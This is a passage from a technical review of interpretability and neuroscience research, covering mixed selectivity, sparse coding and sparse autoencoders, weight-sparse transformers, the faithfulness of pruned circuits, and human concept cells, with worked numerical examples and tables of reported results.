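Neurons that respond to several task variables at once have mixed selectivity, the biological counterpart of polysemantic units. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported many such neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques and argued that these neurons let simple readouts compute more functions.

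This benefit requires nonlinear mixing. Suppose a cue and a context each take the values −1 and 1, which makes four conditions. With one unit per variable, as in a compositional code, a thresholded readout can produce 14 of the 16 ways to divide the conditions into "yes" and "no", but it cannot separate the conditions where the cue and context agree from those where they disagree. Rotating the code makes each unit a linear mix of both variables, but the readout can still produce only 14 divisions. Adding a third unit that is 1 when both variables are 1, and 0 otherwise, makes all 16 possible. For example, weights of −1 on the cue and context units and 4 on the third unit give 2 when the cue and context agree and 0 when they disagree.

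Units like the third one are more flexible but harder to interpret, because neither variable alone describes when they fire. They also aren't covered by the energy theorems, which assume that the next stage only needs to recover each source linearly.

Mixed selectivity may have causes other than flexible readout. A code may mix variables to save energy when some of their combinations never occur. A unit may also only seem to mix variables because an experimenter overlooked one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track the positions of three objects that tended to line up, and each unit followed a single object. When they analysed the units as if only two objects existed, the units for the third seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two.

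### Tasks that separate only after a rotation

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tests whether networks with mixed units can still keep their computations separate. It uses double dissociation, a standard from research on brain damage. Removing one part of the network should impair task A and spare task B, and removing another part should do the reverse.

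They looked for such parts in three ways, each less restrictive than the last: as groups of units, as orthogonal subspaces after a rotation, and as subspaces at any angle after an invertible linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space. They trained the rotation or linear map so that a linear readout from one subspace could perform task A and a linear readout from another could perform task B. They then ran the network on new trials while setting the activity in one subspace to zero at every time step.

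The index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results set to zero. In one set of networks, removing the "motion" subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and on colour from 87% to 84%. Removing the "colour" subspace lowered accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. The index is therefore about 0.31 − 0.03, or 0.28.

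The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared a task that required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive, and others used tanh. The motion and colour networks also used tanh and had to judge either motion or colour, depending on context.

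| Networks | Groups of units | Rotated subspaces | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, 11 tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, 11 tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Searching for a better grouping of the tanh units raised the index only to 0.08. The difference fits the argument from non-negativity, since tanh activity can be negative and needs no baseline, but it isn't a clean test because softplus and tanh also differ in other ways. Tanh acts on each unit separately and so gives the layer a privileged basis, but the tasks did not line up with that basis.

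The fit may find structure too easily, because a rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable parameters and a general linear map has 65,536. The procedure also favoured the more flexible maps. The researchers started training the linear map from the fitted rotation, and every 100 steps they checked an approximate measure of dissociation and kept the best version so far. The linear-map results for the 11-task networks, 0.70 and 0.47, are the highest across all the subspace sizes and limits on stretching that they tried. Small differences between the columns of the table therefore mean little.

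The controls make it unlikely that the flexibility of the linear maps alone produced the dissociations. In the motion and colour networks, maps fitted to the real answers had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers and 0.0009 for 100 random maps per network with the same amounts of stretching. For pairs of tasks that shared most of their computation, such as choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay, the best linear map reached an index of at most 0.05.

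Saha and colleagues did not run the random and shuffled controls on the 11-task networks. Their evidence there is that the fit failed on the related task pairs, which shows that it cannot separate tasks that share machinery. Shuffling the answers for the two unrelated tasks would check the 0.37 and 0.47 more directly.

The motion and colour networks also show why ablation is a better test than a readout. Regression found single directions that predicted the motion and colour evidence well (R² of about 0.77), but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

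The researchers also separated content from style in image models and syntax from meaning in language models, but they tested those subspaces by retrieving similar examples, without ablation. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, when each subspace was a group of units, an image's nearest neighbours in the "style" subspace shared its style 1.1 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the "content" subspace. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 16 after a general linear map. It stayed near 1 when the labels were randomly shuffled. ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, showed little separation with any method. These tests show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the models process them separately.

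### Do brains and networks share preferred axes?

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that separately trained networks often share the same axes, which would be unlikely if the axes of a layer were arbitrary. Axes were consistent between individual brains, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. The preferred axes also kept fewer units active. Common measures that compare only the geometry of patterns do not detect this kind of agreement.

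One explanation for this alignment is that evolution shaped brain cells to respond to things that matter, such as faces and food. But *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks, to which these things don't matter, also develop units selective for them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the demands of a task can themselves make particular axes emerge.

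De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended the comparison to 12 language models. They measured the residual stream, which has no activation function of its own, so there is no obvious reason for its coordinates to be special. For each unit in one model, they found the best-correlated unit in another, then measured that pair's correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's axes.

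Averaged over model pairs, the correlation fell only slightly after rotation, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 comparisons. The models also matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences slightly better before rotation, with average correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. Rotations fitted to maximise the match did better than the original axes in every model, usually by a wide margin. In vision networks and sensory cortex, the original axes come much closer to that maximum.

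Coordinates that vary far more than the rest could explain part of the gap between the original and random axes. A random rotation mixes such a coordinate into every axis, so the rotated axes all resemble it and match other units less well. De Varda and colleagues left out tokens with extreme activity, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

Most of the original axes' advantage over random axes emerged during training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately, may be responsible. Another possibility is that a coordinate of the residual stream responds to the same inputs as the few feed-forward units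 that contribute most to it.

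## Recovering features with sparse dictionaries and sparse weights

Examining units one at a time fails when features share units, but the feature directions may still be recoverable. Researchers have tried learning these directions from the activity of a trained network, and they have tried training networks to represent features in single units. The first approach grew out of a model of the visual cortex.

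### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why many V1 cells respond to an edge of a particular tilt and size in one small part of the image. They described an image patch I as a sum of learned templates φ, each the same size as the patch and multiplied by an amount a. Their method looks for templates and amounts that minimise

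E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term, summed over pixels, is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, σ is a scaling constant, and S can be log(1 + x²) or |x|. Choosing |x| gives an L1 penalty. Both choices favour describing a patch with a few templates.

Learning alternates between updating the amounts and updating the templates. With the templates fixed, each amount grows with the match between its template and the patch, and shrinks because of the sparsity penalty and overlap with other active templates. Suppose two templates of length 1 have a cosine of 0.8, and the patch is identical to the first. Their matches with the patch are 1 and 0.8. With |x| as the penalty, the first amount settles slightly below 1. The overlap between the templates then cancels nearly all of the second template's 0.8, and the remainder is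 too small to overcome the penalty, so the second amount ends at zero. Each template then changes in proportion to its amount times the part of the patch that the weighted sum of templates doesn't reproduce, averaged over many patches.

Templates learned from photographs tend to resemble edges because an edge changes many pixels along a line, so a single active template, a short bar with the right tilt and position, can account for most of it. Principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, so they can't capture this structure. Olshausen and Field noted that noise with the same pairwise correlations as photographs gives components that look identical.

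They trained 192 templates on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten landscape photographs. Most of the templates became localised, tilted bars of different sizes. The kurtosis of the amounts rose from 7 to 20, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The bars were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for V1 cells. The resemblance shows that sparseness can produce such cells, but not that the cortex learns them this way. The method did not explain cells that prefer a direction of movement.

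Another test in the same paper is more relevant to finding features. Olshausen and Field built artificial images from known sparse components, some of which overlapped, and the method recovered those components. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they studied codes with more templates than the input has dimensions, as in a layer that packs in more features than it has dimensions.

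### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers replace the image patch with a layer's activity pattern x, and the templates with a dictionary of feature directions. Finding the best amounts separately for each of billions of patterns is expensive. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that estimates them in one step:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, has one row of weights per feature, and each row takes a weighted sum of the layer's units. Here σ is an activation function that leaves most entries of z at zero. It may be a ReLU combined with an L1 penalty, or a k-winner rule. The decoder, W_dec, has one column per feature. That column is the feature's direction, and the autoencoder adds up the active columns to rebuild the pattern. With the L1 penalty, training minimises

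loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σ z

Designers usually fix every decoder column at length 1, so that the network cannot evade the penalty by rescaling.

In the earlier example, a layer of two units has three feature directions at 120° to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with a ReLU and no biases, it recovers any feature that is active alone. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features at half their true strength. Sparse coding, which searches for the best amounts, would give (1, 1, 0), apart from the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes.

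Features have no labels after training. The usual way to interpret one is to collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead used the weights to find which input tokens match a feature's encoder row and which next tokens its decoder column makes more likely. Averaged over layers, 24% of the features in one Gemma-2 model and 26% in a larger one passed their test for a coherent set of output tokens. These rates depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer.

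Silencing a feature that passed changed its top token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of the same size that did not pass. The other three-quarters of features may still be meaningful, because a feature can affect where the next layer attends without favouring any token.

**Transcoders.** A transcoder has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of a feed-forward block and learns to reproduce the block's output. Each of its features therefore links a condition the encoder detects to what the decoder adds to the output, whereas an autoencoder's features describe a pattern at one point in the network but not the step that produced it. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of its own block and of every later one. Researchers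 can replace the blocks with these transcoders and trace which features influence which others.

The sparsity penalty can distort these traces. Suppose layer 1 computes p, and layer 2 computes q from p. A cross-layer transcoder can make the feature for p write q's effect directly into layer 2, which saves one active feature but hides a step the model performs. Georg Lange argues that cross-layer transcoders miss features in middle layers for this kind of reason. The connections between features can also mislead. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, found useful and harmful connections of every size, so selecting the largest does not isolate the real circuit.

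### When a dictionary recovers the true features

Two conditions matter most: few features are active at once, and they occur in varied combinations. If two features always appear together with the same relative strength, every pattern contains only their sum, and no method can separate them from the activity alone. If few enough are active and the directions are known, the amounts have a unique solution. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that this holds whenever the number of active features is below

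(1 + 1/μ) / 2

where μ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions. For 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, μ is about 0.19, so the guarantee covers only three active features. It is a worst-case guarantee, and typical combinations allow many more.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial patterns in 768 dimensions from known random directions, with about 60 active at a time, and trained each autoencoder on a million patterns. They then paired each learned direction with a true one and averaged the cosines between them, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

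| True features | Match with k-winner rule | Match with ReLU | Variance explained with k-winner rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 81% |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 65% |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 40% |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 40% |

With 12,288 features, the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.14, so the k-winner autoencoder had learned almost none of the true directions, yet it explained 40% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct a good part of the activity with the wrong features. Recovery also fell when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language.

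The noise calculation for packed features suggests why a single encoder step struggles. With 60 features active in 768 dimensions, the noise in each readout is at least √(60/768), or 0.28. A threshold of 0.5 would then produce about 110 false alarms among 3,072 features, or about 450 among 12,288. Choi and colleagues' own method, which searches for the best amounts for every pattern throughout training, recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, so the autoencoders failed to extract information that was present. But features in these tests switched on independently, so the tests do not include the hierarchies that cause some of the worst errors in real dictionaries.

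### Splitting, absorption, error and random seeds

**Splitting.** A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones. When Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, a San Francisco feature in the dictionary of one million directions became two features in the dictionary of four million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The sparsity penalty encourages splitting because, as with birds and animals, using one combined direction takes fewer active features than using two separate ones.

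**Absorption.** A broad feature can also fail to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. If the "animal" and "bird" directions are orthogonal and have length 1, using both for a bird gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single "bird" feature along their sum gives a penalty of only 1.41. The autoencoder therefore learns the combined feature and keeps "animal" for the other animals. Every example that activates the "animal" feature is an animal, so looking at those examples doesn't reveal that the feature misses all birds.

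David Chanin and colleagues named this effect "absorption" in 2024. They used a task with a known answer, identifying the first letter of a word. Some features seemed to detect an initial letter but did not activate on particular words that began with it, because a feature for the word activated instead. They confirmed the effect across hundreds of autoencoders, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it.

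**Reconstruction error.** An L1 penalty shrinks the amount assigned to a feature, even when the feature is correct. If a single direction has length 1 and its true amount is 1, the amount a that minimises ½(1 − a)² + λa is 1 − λ. A λ of 0.2 therefore leaves 4% of the energy unexplained. Choi and colleagues correct this by recalculating the amounts without the penalty once they know which features are active. Features missing from the dictionary cause larger losses. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 features active per token, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced a layer's activity in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

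Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two dictionaries of 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. They also found that dictionaries overlapped less when the autoencoders used a k-winner rule than when they used a ReLU with an L1 penalty.

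In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to find the true directions (correlation 0.90). On real vision and language models, their method raised agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for amounts, compared with the average of six autoencoders. Disagreement between runs is therefore a warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that the features are right, because absorption lowers the training loss in every run and all runs may learn the same incomplete "animal" feature.

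### Detecting concepts

If a dictionary contained the features a model uses, one of its entries should be a good detector for a concept such as harmful intent. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used prompts from users to compare dictionary features with a probe, which is a linear readout trained on labelled examples. A probe on the full activity pattern was nearly perfect, even on types of prompt that were not in its training data. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new types of prompt.

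In the same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder features on 113 classification tasks under conditions that should favour a dictionary, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The features did best on some tasks, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not reliably improve results. Another 2025 benchmark, AxBench, found that a very simple method was among the best at detecting concepts: subtract the average pattern for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and use the difference as a readout.

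*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports the same gap in a network for particle physics. A probe using all 256 dimensions predicted the size of the error in reconstructing a particle's direction, scoring 0.925 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single autoencoder feature passed the validation tests for this task. Principal components, which also need no labels, recovered one of the structures the autoencoder found.

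Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a probe is trained on labels for the concept in question, while a dictionary is trained only to reconstruct activity. Splitting and absorption widen the gap by spreading a concept across several features. These results are strong evidence against using single dictionary features as detectors when labelled examples exist. They are weaker evidence against using a dictionary to find concepts nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do.

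### Training for readable units

Studying a network through a dictionary adds a layer of approximation. One way to avoid this is to study the network's own units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's feed-forward units are already as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Another way is to change the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero.

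After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activities at each point where a block reads or writes.

Limiting the number of connections encourages features to line up with individual units. A unit that reads a feature stored in one residual-stream coordinate needs one nonzero weight, (1, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is spread evenly over four coordinates, the unit needs four, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A dense network can rotate one arrangement into the other without penalty, but in a sparse network the rotation uses three more of the limited connections. Sparse weights therefore give even the residual stream a privileged basis.

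To measure how readable the result was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. They used training to choose which units, attention channels and reads or writes of the residual stream to keep, and fixed everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full network severely damaged performance on its task.

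The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. The first feed-forward block produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The copied signal leads the model to predict the matching mark.

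Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If this account is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, because extra tokens dilute the average, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause a mistake. The complete model failed in both ways, which is the best evidence in the paper that a circuit described what the network does. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the account explains only the few that matter for this task.

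### What readability costs

At a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller and predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

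The models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. According to the paper's appendix, the parts of an H100 chip that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the general-purpose parts that can skip scattered zeros perform about 60 trillion. Gao concluded that the method will probably never be used to train frontier models directly, and set the goal of a fully interpretable model at roughly the level of GPT-3.

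Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the matching change in the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The method worked less well in a second example, which involved predicting a colon.

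Deleting weights from a trained network takes less compute, but Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, found that it made a vision transformer's weights more modular without making its computation more modular. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead split a dense model's weights into sparse parts to avoid training either a dictionary or a sparse model.

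### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) reproduced the main result with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, and on the third the advantage was smaller and less consistent. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori gave four reasons to doubt that they showed what the full model was doing.

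- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".
- In the full model, an attention head looked back at the name. In the pruned circuit the same head attended equally to every token, and worked only because the remaining signals were silent everywhere except on names.
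- Some parts changed their meaning. One was negative for female names in the pruned model and positive for male names in the original.
- Drori pruned on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two people always had opposite genders. Of 77 successful runs, many found a circuit that simply chose the pronoun opposite to the second name. It failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right.

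One explanation, from a comment on the post, is that a search free to delete any units can create behaviours that the network never shows. Suppose 20 units each raise a word's score by 1 and 20 others each lower it by 1, for no net effect. Deleting the second group leaves a score of 20. With thousands of units to choose from, the search can create many such behaviours. The comment suggests letting an adversary decide which of the discarded units to delete and which to leave running, so that a circuit passes only if it works whatever happens to the rest.

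Drori's version of pruning sets discarded activities to zero, whereas OpenAI's sets them to their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they gave circuits of about 100 parts for choosing a pronoun. Another commenter, whose own experiments had generally found smaller circuits with averages, was surprised by this difference but called the evidence that parts change their behaviour "very crisp". Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged in their appendix that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which replaces discarded activities with values drawn from real data. Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed, not that training with sparse weights is.

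Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time from the complete, unpruned model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

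| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12% | 0.4% |

These figures cover only nonzero weights in feed-forward blocks. Drori's two models share an architecture and training text, so the gap between 9.6% and 1.5% is the clearest evidence that sparse training itself makes weights easier to explain. The dense models' results on new text also show how easily a plausible description can fit the examples it was based on without holding more generally. Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no short rule that held reliably.

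Readable circuits can also be incomplete because the network has other ways to reach the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 units each, 14 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the target word. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases, and for some prompts much of it remained.

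## What tests of single units show

Training with sparse weights aims to produce units that people can name. Researchers also name units in brains and ordinary networks. They can test a name in three ways. In the peak test, they find which inputs excite the unit most. In the range test, they measure how well the unit's activity, weak or strong, indicates whether one feature is present. In the ablation test, they silence the unit and measure what the network loses.

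A unit can pass the peak test and fail the other two. Suppose a researcher records a unit's response to 1,000 words, 20 of which refer to Texas. Its activity is 10 for five of the Texas words and 0 for the other 15. It is 3 for 196 of the 980 unrelated words and 0 for the rest. The five words that activate the unit most all refer to Texas, so it looks like a Texas unit.

The range test measures how often the unit is more active for a random Texas word than for a random unrelated word, counting a tie as half. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. A quarter of the Texas words have an activity of 10, which is higher than that of any unrelated word. The others have an activity of 0, which is lower than that of one unrelated word in five and equal to that of the rest. The area is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4, or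 0.55.

Suppose a second unit has an activity of 10 for all 20 Texas words and 0 for everything else. The next stage adds the second unit's activity to a tenth of the first unit's and treats the word as a reference to Texas if the sum exceeds 5. Silencing the first unit lowers the sum from 11 to 10 for five words but changes no answers.

Ablation can also understate a unit's role. If two units carry the same signal, silencing either one may have no effect, even though silencing both removes the feature. In a rotated code, by contrast, silencing a unit with no clear meaning of its own damages several features at once.

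### Concept cells

The best-known evidence for meaningful single units in people comes from recordings in patients with severe epilepsy. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and nearby areas in eight patients. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. A few hours later, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object that had excited at least one unit.

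One unit in a patient's hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and barely or not at all for the other 80 pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Such units became known as concept cells.

The screening session was a peak test, and the second session was a limited range test. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. Eight of the 51 responded to two subjects. The ROC areas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94, and the Aniston unit's area was 1.00.

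A unit's response to many pictures of a person is weaker evidence that it represents that person than a response to anything that refers to them. Only eight of the 132 responsive units fired for both a person and the person's written name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that 86 of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name, and uses the term "concept cell" only for those 86.

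These tests cover only a small share of the concepts a patient knows, because a patient sees about 100 pictures in half an hour but knows many thousands of people and things. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 concepts and a cell responds to 100 of them, or one in 200. Even if the patient sees 80 pictures of different things besides the one that the cell responds to, the chance that the cell responds to none of those 80 is 0.995⁸⁰, or 67%. Most such cells would therefore appear to respond to only one concept.

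### How many concepts does each cell respond to?

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated the fraction of stimuli that a unit responds to, using recordings of 1,425 units in 11 patients. They treated each response as either on or off, assumed that every unit responds to the same fraction of all possible stimuli, and calculated which fractions would make the recorded numbers of responses likely. The average estimate was 0.54% when a response had to exceed the unit's baseline by five standard deviations, and 1.2% when the threshold was three.

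An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different things, and 0.54% of those is roughly 50 to 150. By the same estimate, each thing activates about 5 million of the roughly one billion neurons in this part of the brain.

Waydo and colleagues regarded their estimate as an upper bound, because most neurons near an electrode stay silent for a whole session and are not counted. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, add that the pictures showed people and places that mattered to the patients, which makes responses more likely. The most selective cells are also easy to miss, since the set probably doesn't include a picture they respond to. It is also possible that the cells track only things that are currently relevant to the person, perhaps a few hundred at a time, in which case each cell might respond to just one or a few of them.

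The assumption that all cells are equally selective fits the data poorly. With a fraction of 0.54%, the model predicted that about 16 units per session would respond to about 18 pictures, but in the recordings about 8 units responded to about 16 pictures. Half as many units responded as predicted, and each responded to about two pictures instead of 1.3, though Waydo and colleagues considered the agreement good. Both differences would arise if a few cells respond often and the rest almost never.

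Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, fitted models to a later set of recordings. A model with one level of selectivity for all cells fitted extremely badly, while a model with two groups of cells fitted the hippocampal data well. In the two-group model, 7% of the cells respond to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% respond to about 0.1%, so the small group produces about two-thirds of all responses. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, a cell in the small group would respond to 260 to 780 of them and a typical cell to 10 to 30. A researcher would need to show thousands of pictures to measure a typical cell's selectivity directly.

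These numbers depend on the threshold the researcher sets for a response, since anything weaker counts as silence. Magyar and Collins note that another common measure of sparseness, which includes weak responses, gives values of 30% to 40%. They argue that this measure can mostly reflect variation among weak responses and miss a cell's few strong ones. Neither measure shows whether the brain uses the weak responses.

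### Does context change the response?

In 2025, Rey and colleagues tested whether a cell's response to a person also depends on the situation. Nine patients learned short stories, each with a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the storyteller visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan. Each session had four stories, two about each of two people or, in a few sessions, two about each of two places. The researchers chose each pair of people or places because at least one of the two had excited a recorded unit during screening.

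While the patients learned the stories, 33 units responded more to one person or place than to the other. Only one responded differently to the two stories about its preferred subject. The researchers could follow 22 of these units while the patients retold the stories from memory, and none of their responses depended on the story. A decoder that used every recorded unit identified the person or place on 84% of learning trials but the story on only 46%, where guessing would give 50%.

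The researchers used the same picture of a person in both stories, which might have hidden an effect of context. The recall results make this less likely, because patients saw no picture during recall. The evidence is weaker for the 704 units that did not prefer either subject. None responded differently to the two stories at a significance level of 1%, although about seven should have done so by chance. The test was probably too strict for cells that fire only a few spikes, so it could have missed weak effects of context.

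A task can change what a concept cell responds to. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues recorded 61 concept cells while patients compared pictures (*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, 2021). Of these cells, 33 also responded to pictures of other things, but only when the patient had to compare those things with the cell's preferred concept. A range test based on what is on the screen would count these responses as false alarms, although the patient was probably thinking of the preferred concept.

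The feature that a cell signals can also be uncertain. Runnan Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some of these cells respond to visual features that several faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and counted responses just two standard deviations above baseline, which means many of the responses may have been chance fluctuations. They describe a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. An association learned from the films could explain this, but one example does not rule out a role for visual features in other cells.

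Researchers cannot run the ablation test on human concept cells. If millions of cells respond to each person, losing one would probably make little difference. Silencing a single neuron did impair odour discrimination in flies, but that neuron inhibits the entire layer of cells that represent odours, so the result does not show that losing one of those cells would matter.

### Selective units in image classifiers

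Ablation is easy in artificial networks. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly units in image classifiers preferred one class of image, then silenced units and measured the loss of accuracy. The highly selective units turned out to matter no more than the others. The index of selectivity, which Park later used for digit classifiers, is

selectivity = (m − o) / (m + o)

where m is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and o is its average activity over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them.

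A unit with a high index can carry less information than a unit with a lower one. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit that is active for only one class has an index of 1, and learning whether it is active provides 0.47 bits of information about the class on average. A unit that is equally active for five classes is harder to name and has an index of 0.38, since o is 4/9, but it provides a full bit because it always halves the number of possible classes.

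In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added the class selectivity index to the training loss to raise or lower selectivity during training. Discouraging selectivity improved accuracy in some networks, and encouraging it reduced accuracy. Ablation tests what a trained network depends on, whereas this experiment let networks learn a different solution. The results show that image classifiers can do well without class-selective units, but such units may still matter in networks that have them.

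Both studies measured selectivity for whole classes. A unit that detects wheels would score low, because cars, lorries and bicycles all have wheels, even though its meaning is clear and a later layer may depend on it. The results are evidence against judging a unit's importance by its class selectivity, but they do not show that units lack meaning.

### Two hundred units for subject–verb agreement

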